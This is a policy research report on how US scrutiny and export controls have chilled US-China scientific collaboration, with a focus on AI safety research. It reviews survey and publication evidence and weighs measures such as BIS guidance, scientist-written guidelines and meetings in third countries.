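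Small nonprofits are vulnerable to retaliation mainly because they have little time and money. A university can have its lawyers handle a subpoena while its other work continues, but a group of six people may have to stop work to search its own emails. Losing its tax-exempt status would be worse, because many donors could no longer deduct their gifts.

These weaknesses often occur together. A Chinese-born researcher at a small American nonprofit may be on a work visa that depends on that employer, so an inquiry that closed the nonprofit could also force the researcher to leave the country. The same person is often the only one in the office who speaks Chinese and has contacts in Beijing. If that employee decides not to take part in joint work, the nonprofit may have no joint projects at all.

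## What surveys and publication records show

Surveys and publication records cover thousands of people, so they are better evidence of how many scientists have changed their behaviour because of prosecutions and hostile letters than the prosecutions and letters themselves. But most of this research is about science in general, and much of the data predates the AI chip controls of October 2022.

### How Americans judge a project with a Chinese partner

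Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, ran two experiments on how Americans judge research with Chinese partners. They showed scientists in the United States an invented proposal to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research. Each scientist's version had a randomly chosen partner, German or Chinese, and a randomly chosen subject: batteries, biotechnology, robotics or environmental science. Every version described the research as unclassified and not subject to export controls. The scientists said whether the NSF should fund the project if it passed peer review, fund it only on further conditions, or reject it.

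The first group below is 7,154 scientists. The second is 1,249 people who work on or study foreign policy.

| | German partner | Chinese partner |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists: fund | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| Scientists: fund with conditions | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Scientists: reject | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Policy group: fund | 68.2% | 27.6% |
| Policy group: fund with conditions | 29.6% | 59.8% |
| Policy group: reject | 2.3% | 12.6% |

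Respondents were randomly assigned a version, so the partner's country must have caused the gaps. Few people wanted to reject the Chinese project outright. Most of those who withheld full support wanted safeguards. Among the scientists, 53% wanted the Chinese partner to have no military ties, and about 35% wanted the same of the German partner.

The policy group includes 768 scholars of international relations, 254 current or former officials and 227 people from think tanks. Among the scholars, 34% were willing to fund the Chinese project without conditions, compared with 16% of the officials and 18% of the think-tank staff. Because most of the group are scholars, the overall figure of 28% overstates officials' willingness to do so.

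Scientists who had already worked with Chinese colleagues showed about the same gap as those who had not. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, correctly reports that the penalty also persists among Asian American scientists, but the detailed results show that it is smaller among Asian scientists than among others. It is larger among older scientists with more publications and grants, who probably have more influence over what gets funded.

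This experiment measures opinion more than fear, because nobody risks punishment for approving an invented proposal. The demand for safeguards against military use fits the view that caution towards Chinese partners is warranted. But the gap was almost as large for environmental science as for robotics, so respondents seem to have reacted to the country more than to any particular danger. If reviewers treat AI safety the same way, they could be nearly as suspicious of a joint paper on reporting AI accidents as of a joint hacking test. An American researcher who expects this may choose a British partner to improve the chance of a grant. In publication records, that choice would look the same as one made from fear of punishment.

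Only about 4.5% of the scientists invited completed the survey. Furnas and colleagues weighted the answers to match the wider population on career age, citations and field, but people with strong opinions about China may still have been more likely to reply. Germany is a close US ally, so a comparison with a neutral country would probably give a smaller gap. The survey's introduction mentioned concerns about foreign influence, which may have made all respondents more cautious.

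### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

The best-known survey of fear is from Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, which the journal PNAS published the following year. They questioned 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
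| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Want to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who have held one) | 45% |
| Are afraid of conducting research | 42% |

The 72% who felt unsafe had reasons besides fear of the government. When asked why, 67% cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence. The share who worried about collaborating with China, also 65%, is more relevant here, although a worried scientist may still go ahead with a project.

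The answers about grants link fear to behaviour more clearly. Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. Those fears match the China Initiative prosecutions, which were mostly about disclosure. They apply less to an AI safety nonprofit that is funded by private donations and fills in few federal forms.

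Engineers and computer scientists, the group closest to AI, were among the more fearful. They were also more likely to consider avoiding federal grants, seemingly because they were more afraid of doing research.

The survey probably overstates how common the fear was. Xie and colleagues had no list of all Chinese American scientists from which to draw a random sample. They worked on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to the case against Gang Chen, and people who were already worried had more reason to answer. As an invented example, if 40% of 10,000 scientists felt unsafe, and a fifth of them replied but only one in 20 of the others did, there would be 800 replies from people who felt unsafe and 300 from people who did not. The survey result would then be 73% instead of 40%. The researchers themselves warn that the survey's likely biases exaggerate the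 harm. They add that two similar surveys had consistent results, which is only partly reassuring, since those surveys may have had the same problem.

During the survey, prosecutors dropped the charges against Chen and the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, so fear may have eased afterwards. The investigations since 2025 may have revived it.

Xie and colleagues had no comparison group of other scientists. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 survey by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li that included one. In that survey, 50.7% of Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of surveillance by the US government, compared with 11.7% of non-Chinese scientists. If AI safety is similar, an average for the whole field would hide a great deal of fear among a minority of researchers, who may also have the most contacts in China.

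### Students, citations and output after 2016

Flynn and colleagues studied behaviour rather than feelings. They treated 2016, when anti-Chinese rhetoric rose during the American presidential campaign, as the start of a period of tension. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. If, for example, enrolment in American doctoral programmes fell by six percentage points among Chinese students and by two among others, the researchers would attribute the extra four points to the tension. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, as they had before 2016.

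The researchers identified ethnically Chinese people by their names and took their careers from online CVs and publication records. They found these changes relative to the comparison groups:

| What they measured | Sample | Change after 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnically Chinese students' chance of starting a doctorate in the US | 129,223 doctoral students | 15% lower |
| Ethnically Chinese graduates' chance of taking a first job in the US | 50,890 graduates of US institutions | 4% lower |
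| Share of references to American work in papers from China | 2.1 million papers | About 6.5% lower |
| Publications by ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | 273,316 researchers, including the comparison group | 8–11% lower |
| Rate at which those researchers stopped publishing | The same researchers | 10% higher |

These figures are from a May 2025 revision. Lim (2024), in *Washington's scrutiny of Chinese and Chinese American scientists is hurting their productivity*, reported the first version's estimates, which were 16% for enrolment and up to 6% for lost productivity. The enrolment estimate barely changed, but the productivity estimate rose considerably, so it may be sensitive to how the researchers chose their comparison group.

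American teams did not cite Chinese work any less on average, but American-based teams with ethnically Chinese members did. Flynn and colleagues think these researchers may have wanted to avoid signalling ties to China. Citing a published paper is lawful and takes no effort, so this is one of the stronger signs of fear in the data.

They argue that a chilling effect explains the changes better than formal policy does. They give several reasons:

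- The changes began in 2016, but the China Initiative and the new limits on student visas came in 2018.
- Ethnically Chinese students with no education in China also became less likely to start American doctorates, although the fall was smaller. Researchers without Chinese partners, funding or addresses lost about as much output as those with such ties.
- Enrolment fell in Republican-leaning states but not in Democratic-leaning ones. At one university in a Republican-leaning state, applications from Chinese nationals fell by about a third relative to others, while a university in a Democratic-leaning state saw no such fall.
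- The rate at which officials refused student visas to Chinese applicants did not jump in 2016.

The comparison between states is the most persuasive of these, because national visa policy applies in every state. But the application data come from two universities, the only ones that supplied suitable records, and something else about either one could have caused the difference.

The early start of the decline is harder to interpret than Flynn and colleagues suggest. Most students who began a doctorate in autumn 2016 had applied around the end of 2015 and accepted a place in the spring, well before Donald Trump won the election. Campaign speeches may have put some of them off, but the decline could also have had another cause. The researchers checked some alternatives and found, for instance, that Chinese students were not staying at home in greater numbers and that many went to other English-speaking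 countries instead.

They also concede that they cannot identify a single cause. Professors of Chinese descent may have published less partly because fewer Chinese students joined their laboratories. In that case, fear would have kept students away, and the professors would have published less without being afraid themselves.

For AI safety, the main limitation is that the data end in 2019, three years before the AI chip controls, so they cannot show how anyone responded to those controls. The early cutoff does keep the pandemic out of the results. The data do show that political hostility can change scientists' behaviour before any rule requires it.

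### The investigations of medical researchers

In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known investigations covered 214 scientists, and about 90% of the cases involved China. Some scientists lost grants or jobs.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, used these investigations to study how scrutiny affects research. They followed 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and compared them with 78,086 who had published with other foreign colleagues but not Chinese ones.

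After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties published about 2% fewer medical and life-science papers than expected from the comparison group. Citations to their papers in these fields, a measure of the work's influence, fell by about 10%.

This comparison accounts for the pandemic better than a simple count of joint papers does, because every researcher in it had worked with foreign colleagues. The decline also began in 2019, before the pandemic. COVID-19 policies in China could still have affected the later years, but the decline was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on Chinese partners, which suggests that the investigations contributed to it.

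The 214 scientists investigated equal only 0.6% of the group with Chinese ties. Even if all of them had stopped publishing, that would explain only part of the fall in citations, so the investigations probably affected many scientists who had not been accused of anything.

Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists to find out why output had fallen. The interviews suggested three causes: less NIH funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and a chilling effect. Several scientists said they were less willing to start new projects with people in China and had moved to other topics. Twelve interviews cannot show how much each cause mattered, but they connect the fall in output to decisions the scientists described.

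This is the strongest evidence that official scrutiny can reduce lawful scientific work well beyond the people under investigation. It is less certain that scrutiny would have the same effect in AI safety. Medical researchers depend heavily on one federal agency, the NIH, which investigated hundreds of them. AI safety groups have many private donors and have not faced a comparable campaign.

### Universities on the Entity List

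In a smaller study of export controls themselves, *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, Lu and Xiao (2025) examined more than 300,000 papers from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with historic ties to the defence industry. The Commerce Department had put all seven on the Entity List by the end of 2020.

The universities' joint papers with Americans grew from 2007 to 2019 and then fell, while their papers with other foreign partners kept growing until 2023. Neither the pandemic nor the growth in Chinese output can easily explain why only the papers with Americans declined, because the pandemic also disrupted travel to Europe and Chinese output grew whoever the partners were.

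The Entity List doesn't ban joint research that uses no controlled material and is meant for publication. A large fall therefore suggests that people went further than the list required, but it doesn't show why, and only some of the possible reasons involve fear of punishment. Lu and Xiao mention that the US increasingly refused visas to students and staff from these universities. American universities may also have discouraged the work, or scientists may not have wanted to help institutions close to the Chinese military.

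The study is preliminary, and its authors say they have not yet measured how much of the decline the sanctions caused. It also gives two different totals for papers led by Americans. A comparison with similar Chinese universities that were not on the US list would be more useful, because it would show whether the decline was limited to the listed universities.

### Joint papers in AI

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney has analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years. According to The Wire China, she found that AI partnership between the US and China peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint publications has been declining in recent years. The magazine gives no yearly figures and does not explain how she measured the peak, so its account does not show whether the number of joint AI papers fell or just grew more slowly than other papers.

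The 2019 peak came three years before the AI chip controls, so those controls cannot have started the decline, though they may have made it worse. The China Initiative and the first large actions against Huawei had begun by 2019, and the pandemic followed within months.

WIRED, by contrast, found that American and Chinese researchers had largely kept writing papers together at NeurIPS. Both findings can be right, because Zhang's data come from Web of Science, which covers journals better than conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their best work. Even at NeurIPS, the share of joint papers could have fallen if the total number of papers grew faster than the number of joint ones.

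According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and stayed in first place through the end of their data series. Most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-authors. The series leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it ends just as the chip controls began.

China's rank as Americans' largest partner on safety papers is evidence against a complete break before 2023, but it is much weaker evidence against a partial one. If Americans wrote 100 safety papers with Chinese colleagues one year and 60 the next, China would still rank first as long as Britain had fewer than 60.

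Concordia AI's database extends to mid-2026, but the widely cited figures from it count all Chinese safety papers, including those with no American authors. Counting the papers with American co-authors would be a simple way to update the record. The update would need to include both the number of joint papers and their share of the total, because Chinese safety research has grown so quickly.

### Why a falling share does not prove a chill

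The share of joint papers can fall even if nobody stops working together. Suppose American and Chinese researchers each publish 100,000 papers a year, including 10,000 written jointly. Joint work is then 10% of each country's output. If China doubles its output and everything else stays the same, joint work falls to 5% of Chinese papers but remains 10% of American ones.

China's research output has grown fast enough for this to matter. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* notes that China passed the United States as the largest producer of scientific articles around 2020 and now has almost twice the American share of world output. The director of the Association for Computing Machinery told The Wire China that authors based in China led 40% of the association's articles in 2025, double the figure for 2020.

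A fall in joint work as a share of American papers is harder to explain this way, because having more Chinese scientists available as partners should have raised that share. Jia and colleagues found that the share's growth slowed in 2019 and that the share then fell in the life sciences, which is better evidence that something was discouraging the work.

Fear is only one possible cause of the fall in joint papers by US and Chinese researchers. The pandemic stopped most travel between the two countries, and new projects often begin when people meet. Since a paper can take years to write, the effects may have lasted well after the borders reopened. The United States also limited visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields in 2018, and some of those students would have gone on to write papers with both their American professors and colleagues at home. In March 2020, China stopped encouraging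 its academics to publish in international journals, which may have moved some work out of the databases researchers use to count papers.

Some scientists may also have hidden their Chinese ties without ending them. Xie and colleagues cite a sharp fall by 2021 in the number of scientists who listed employers in both countries. If a professor stops listing a second post in Beijing, a paper can look purely American even though the same people did the work. Fear would then lower the count of joint papers without any research being lost.

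New funding rules will make the records after 2025 even harder to interpret. The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* reports that the Defense Department can no longer fund fundamental research involving institutions on one of its lists, which has more than 100 entries and now includes two of China's leading universities. Tang (2026) says in a Chinese state newspaper article, *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation*, that the NSF plans a similar ban from the 2027 fiscal year, covering institutions on the Entity List and a Defense Department list.

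An American professor who drops a listed partner to keep an NSF grant is following the grant's terms. Tang predicts that the ban will also discourage Americans from working with other Chinese researchers. Publication records could test this prediction. If joint papers fall only at listed universities, the funding rules are probably responsible. If they fall just as much at unlisted ones, either the rules have scared researchers away from partners they don't cover, or something else is discouraging work with China as a whole.

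### Which studies come closest to isolating fear

Each of the existing studies does only part of what it would take to isolate a chilling effect:

| Study | Asks about fear | Measures actual work | Has a comparison group | Covers the period after October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furnas and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes | Only moves back to China | No | No |
| Flynn and colleagues | No, but cites surveys | Yes | Yes | No |
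| Jia and colleagues | In 12 interviews | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lu and Xiao | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Bucknall and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |

Jia and colleagues come closest to answering the question because they study a clear official action, use a large comparison group and report scientists' own explanations. But their main figures don't separate the effects of fear from those of lost grants and missing students. Flynn and colleagues have better evidence that people without direct ties to China changed their behaviour, but they infer the reason.

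None of these studies surveyed AI safety researchers as a group. A survey of them could follow the method of Furnas and colleagues by describing a lawful joint project with a Chinese university and asking whether the respondent would take part. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would also read that the Commerce Department had confirmed in writing that the project needed no licence. If that half were much more willing to join, uncertainty about the law would be holding people back. Another version could separately test fear of political attention by promising that Congress would not learn who had taken part.

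The small size of the field would make a survey's results imprecise. If 100 people answered, 50 in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 20 percentage points. Even a gap as large as the 18 points Furnas and colleagues found among scientists could be due to chance. With 400 people, the margin would be about ten points. A survey would therefore have to include people who work on AI safety generally, not just the few who already specialise in China.

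People who fear attention may also be reluctant to admit it, even in an anonymous survey. Researchers can reduce this problem by showing one group four ordinary reasons for turning down a project and another group the same four plus fear of the US government. Respondents say only how many of the reasons apply to them, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.5 reasons and the second 1.9, about 40% of people are held back by fear. This method is less precise than a direct question, so it would need even more respondents.

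## Ways to make lawful exchange safer for those who take part

Labenz argued on The Cognitive Revolution that the US government should publicly tell safety researchers they may work with Chinese colleagues, even if it keeps its chip controls. He wants it to announce that "AI safety and control research collaborations are okay". One of his examples is an American organisation that audits AI models and wants to work with a Chinese group that might become an auditor too.

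Officials could issue such a statement in a day, and a nonprofit's directors could show it to a nervous lawyer or donor. It would help most with the fear Labenz describes. But a statement about chips alone would leave out the rules most likely to affect unpublished safety work, which are the control list, the Entity List and the ban on supporting weapons programmes.

A broader statement would be risky because "AI safety research" has no clear legal boundary. The term covers hacking benchmarks and tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen, and a company could also label work on more capable models as safety research. Officials could more easily defend a statement that named particular activities, such as writing joint papers for publication or agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, and left unpublished tests of dangerous abilities under the ordinary rules.

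Labenz also wants the president to promise that visiting China will not count against security clearance applicants. Employees of leading AI companies had told him they would love to go but thought it too dangerous, and people who hoped to work in government were staying away to protect their chances. This promise would not cover continuing contact with Chinese nationals, which may worry clearance officers more. The officers would also object to ignoring travel altogether, since foreign intelligence services can use visits to find recruits. They might accept a narrower promise that a reported trip would not by itself disqualify an applicant.

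### Guidance and licences from BIS

BIS, which enforces the export rules, could give researchers more dependable answers. It can publish guidance for everyone, give one organisation an advisory opinion on a particular question, or license a particular transfer. Official answers can end over-compliance quickly. In 2019 IEEE stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers, then let them resume within a week, after the Commerce Department had explained the rules.

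To get an advisory opinion, an organisation that fears the export-control agency must describe its project and its Chinese partner to that agency. The opinion then covers only the facts in the request. Public guidance with worked examples would help more people and would not require anyone to disclose a project.

Bloomfield and colleagues make the most detailed proposals, although they wrote them for biological testing inside the United States. They want BIS and the State Department to confirm that good-faith tests serve national security, explain which licences testers need and promise to answer applications within a fixed time. They also want BIS to state that such testing does not break the ban on supporting weapons programmes. That assurance would help any American who tests models for biological risk, including one who discusses published methods with Chinese colleagues.

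Their second proposal is an exemption that would let approved organisations test with foreign specialists without a licence for each exchange. To prevent abuse, the organisations might have to screen staff, keep records for the government and undergo audits. Chinese specialists would probably not qualify. OpenAI has asked for something similar, a general authorisation for companies to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

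Too wide an exemption could also weaken developers' incentive to test their models carefully before release. A developer may breach export law if its public model gives controlled biological information to foreign users. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep that pressure on companies while making the tests easier.

BIS can already issue licenses that cover repeated transfers to named foreign partners over several years. Such a license could suit a long project with a Chinese university that is not on the Entity List, but BIS would probably refuse one for a listed partner such as BAAI.

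### Why legal clarity gives only partial protection

Written guidance from BIS would make prosecution much less likely, because a court could hardly find that a researcher who had followed it broke the law wilfully. BIS would also find it awkward to fine someone for doing what it had recommended.

Political accusations and funding decisions do not depend on export law. Tom Cotton cited a panel hosted by Bernie Sanders when he asked for a criminal investigation, even though the panel raised no export question. A donor can also stop supporting a project that BIS considers lawful. BIS cannot make commitments for the agencies that grant visas and clearances, and a later Commerce Secretary could withdraw its guidance.

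The hypothetical nonprofit cancelled its workshop because the expected cost of an inquiry, $30,000, was more than the $20,000 it stood to gain. Guidance would change that decision only if it removed more than a third of the risk. If half of the risk came from doubts about export law, guidance that resolved them would lower the expected cost to $15,000, and the workshop would go ahead. If only a quarter of the risk came from those doubts, the expected cost would still be $22,500, and the nonprofit would cancel.

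Political support from national leaders could reduce some of the remaining risk. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in ChinaTalk before the September summit that statements by the two leaders in favour of safety talks would give "top-cover for practical engagement". Critics have a harder time calling a meeting disloyal when the president has just endorsed its subject. But this protection lasts only while the president remains interested, and members of the other party may not be swayed by his endorsement.

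### Guidelines written by scientists

Wagner and Simon would have scientists, rather than officials, set the limits on exchange. Their brief for the Quincy Institute sorts research into three tiers according to what harm it could do, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Research is green if all three risks are low, yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two or more are high or if the consequences alone would be catastrophic.

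Green research would be fully open to Chinese partners. A university's research security officers would review yellow research, applying standard criteria and consulting the government where necessary. Scientists would also register yellow projects with an outside body, naming the partner and the general subject but not the details. Red research would be classified or restricted to Americans.

The plan would help professors who fear being singled out, because they could point to a standard that the whole field had accepted. University lawyers could also rely on that standard instead of guessing. Wagner and Simon want the register's rules to bar anyone from using it for surveillance or enforcement, but scientists cannot bind Congress, and a committee with subpoena power might seek the register as a list of everyone who works with China.

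For AI safety, the plan as drafted offers less than its title suggests. "Smart openness" provisionally rates AI red, though it suggests that theoretical machine learning and language processing could move to yellow or green. Even yellow work would be open mainly to close allies such as Britain and Australia. Researchers could petition to work with China in fields where it leads the world, but that would be hard to argue for AI safety, in which RAND judged the United States to be ahead in early 2025. The rule on catastrophic consequences could also keep much of the field red, since many safety researchers study catastrophes.

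Some safety work might qualify as green even if AI in general stays red. Wagner and Simon list standardisation among the subjects that suit full openness, and this could include a common format for reporting AI incidents. That would fit Bucknall and colleagues' view that shared protocols are among the safer things for rivals to work on.

Skeptics of the exchange will object that scientists who want to collaborate would be judging their own projects. Wagner and Simon would invite officials to supply information about threats but give them no vote on the classifications. Congress may not trust a system in which the government can only advise. Wagner and Simon call their scheme a "working hypothesis", and it would need years of committee work before a university could rely on it.

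### Publishing first

A small group can act on its own by publishing its work before discussing it with Chinese colleagues. This takes almost no effort and removes most of the export-law risk, even with a partner on the Entity List, as long as nobody adds unpublished details in the discussion.

Open publication works poorly for tests that lose their value once developers can train on the answers, and it is the wrong approach for dangerous material. A tool that finds flaws in real software may do more harm on a public website than if it were shared privately with one careful Chinese professor. Researchers could publish the method and a few harmless examples, and keep the rest private. Their Chinese colleagues could then build their own version, though the two sides would lose some of the benefit of checking each other's results.

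Publishing material before sharing it with Chinese partners gives a research group little protection against a hostile letter from politicians, who may object to the relationship as well as to what the group shares. But it lets the group show exactly what its partners received.

### Choosing subjects that carry less risk

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries already think alike. They compared 430 passages from 44 policy and company documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. Agreement was strongest on the dangers of unreliable systems and of telling users too little, on the use of AI to improve safety and on the need to consult many kinds of people. It was weakest on privacy, liability and limits on chips and data. The authors suggested a different forum for each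 group of subjects:

| Subject | Suggested forum |
|---|---|
| Testing for abilities that threaten national security, and keeping advanced AI from non-state actors | Government talks |
| Reliability, robustness and adversarial testing of commercial products | Standards bodies |
| Watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content | Industry groups |
| Computing thresholds, registration of models, and AI tools that help with safety work | Track II dialogues |

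Leaving the most sensitive subjects to officials would protect private researchers. The Biden administration also set a useful precedent when it created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese organisations on technical standards. The government has therefore already accepted that a blacklist should not stop every kind of technical contact.

The study measures agreement, not security risk. For example, it rates agreement on dangerous capabilities as moderate, but a joint test of those capabilities could expose far more than a joint paper on reliability. The study is also becoming outdated. The researchers finished their analysis in June 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many from a Biden order that has since been rescinded.

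Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible subjects for a government dialogue, scoring each from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value in reducing serious risks. Seven of the raters were former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six worked on AI safety or in Track II dialogues.

Both groups thought the subjects valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful. They gave only two subjects a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The safety group was more optimistic about nearly everything. Four subjects did best on feasibility and value combined:

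- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The poll had 13 respondents, drawn from Kimmel's professional contacts and referrals, so it is closer to a round of interviews than a survey. Still, the gap between the groups is a useful warning to safety researchers, because the respondents who had attended official negotiations were more pessimistic.

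The results are a poor guide to what private groups can safely discuss. Biological weapons ranked near the top because both governments fear them, but biology is where American export law is strictest. A nonprofit that wants to avoid legal trouble would do better to discuss incident reporting or product reliability and leave detailed talks on pathogens to officials.

Critics of such talks see a danger even in harmless subjects. Kimmel reports their argument that China gives up very little and gains time while the talks drag on. The two sides may also mean different things by the same words. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protection from foreign technology as well as protection for users. Private researchers can reduce this problem by working on something concrete, such as a form for reporting accidents, because vague agreement is harder to hide when they have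 to specify each field.

### Meeting in a third country

American and Chinese researchers already meet in third countries, in cities such as Venice, Geneva and Singapore. Meeting there spares Americans a Chinese visa application and a trip to China that a clearance officer might question. It may also be easier for Chinese engineers than travelling to the United States, though they may still need official approval.

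Meeting in a third country does very little to reduce the legal risk under American law, since giving a listed institute controlled information is no safer in Geneva than in Beijing. It also wouldn't reassure someone who worries that results will reach the Chinese military, because participants take what they learn home.

Meeting in Singapore has become slightly more complicated. Since 19 November, exporters have needed licences to send advanced computing items, and related software and technology, to Singapore and four other countries, with an exclusion for some American-owned recipients, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This should not affect a talk about published work, but it could affect researchers who want to demonstrate an unpublished method for checking what an advanced chip has been doing. Such a method is one of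 the more useful things they could show Chinese colleagues.

### Experts alongside the official dialogue

Private experts would be better protected if their own government had asked for their help. Kimmel wants Washington to invite public comments on what the AI talks should cover, as it did for the new US-China Board of Trade, and to keep in closer contact with the Track II dialogues. Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West. A nonprofit that had answered an official request and then discussed the same subject with Chinese colleagues could show that it was not conducting its own foreign policy.

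In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would give the larger role to technical experts inside government agencies, who would meet regularly and share methods for testing models. This might make the official talks more competent, but it would protect outside researchers only if the agencies included them. Those left out might even look more suspicious than before.

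American negotiators told Labenz that in earlier rounds of talks with China they spoke candidly while the Chinese side took notes and shared little. If this continued, an expert channel would mainly inform Beijing. Former officials interviewed by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, argued instead that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Both can be true, and which side learns more depends largely on whether each must share something, such as its own test results, before it receives anything.

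### Keeping safety talks apart from chip controls

If safety exchange becomes part of a bargain over chips, researchers could lose it whenever the bargain fails. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want to keep the two separate. Under their plan, neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other's concessions. Each would explain what it does about a risk and adopt whatever it found useful. They would also keep China's open-source policy and its access to American models off the agenda.

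Some supporters of strict controls also think safety cooperation can be kept separate from them. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, wants them tightened but thinks this would not rule out cooperation on safety. According to Domino Theory, he believes China sees American interest in talks as an opportunity to win concessions. Anthropic argues that a secure American lead would help safety, because companies and governments would be under less pressure and could spend more time on testing.

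Others doubt that Beijing will accept a separation between safety talks and export controls. The consultant Paul Triolo thinks a strategy that openly aims to hold China back will make technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. The head of a Chinese AI policy institute told Labenz that relaxing the controls was the first thing he would advise. Labenz would trade chips for Chinese manufacturing knowledge in fields such as batteries and robotics.

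A serious security weakness of such a bargain is that the United States would hand over chips it could not easily take back in return for promises it could not easily check. Kimmel recalls the 2015 agreement against hacking to steal trade secrets, which was short-lived and unenforceable partly because neither side trusted the other to judge a hacker's intent.

The events of 2026 suggest that Beijing will complain about chip controls but will not necessarily abandon talks over them. BIS (2026) announced new limits on remote access to advanced chips on 15 November, and they took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reported Bessent's view that competition over AI would not affect the agreement on military decisions. This is better evidence that cooperation can be kept separate from the controls than the 2024 Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegation concentrated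 on the controls. But the Shenzhen agreement required little of either side, and Beijing might bargain harder over a more demanding commitment, such as inspections of data centres.

In practice the governments have not kept AI talks separate from trade and export controls. The September dialogue on AI took place within the trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry said it would stay in close contact on follow-up work through the same mechanism, according to Global Times. Bessent leads the talks for the US, and BIS says that his department and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule. A separation would be more credible if different people handled the AI talks and the chip rules.

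### What the governments had done by December 2026

Neither government had given private safety researchers the assurance they most need. BIS's November announcement concerned chips and servers and offered no reassurance about research. It is unclear whether BIS has acted on the proposals for biological testing.

China's draft export controls would grant automatic licences for some joint research, which is the closest either side has come to a general licence. If Beijing keeps this provision in the final rules, Chinese scientists could have a clearer official route to joint work than their American partners, though they might still need permission to travel.

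Official contact advanced further in September, when the two governments agreed on the incident channel. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit that week produced no formal AI agreement. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

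EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not explain who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a line can go unused. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not put the call through.
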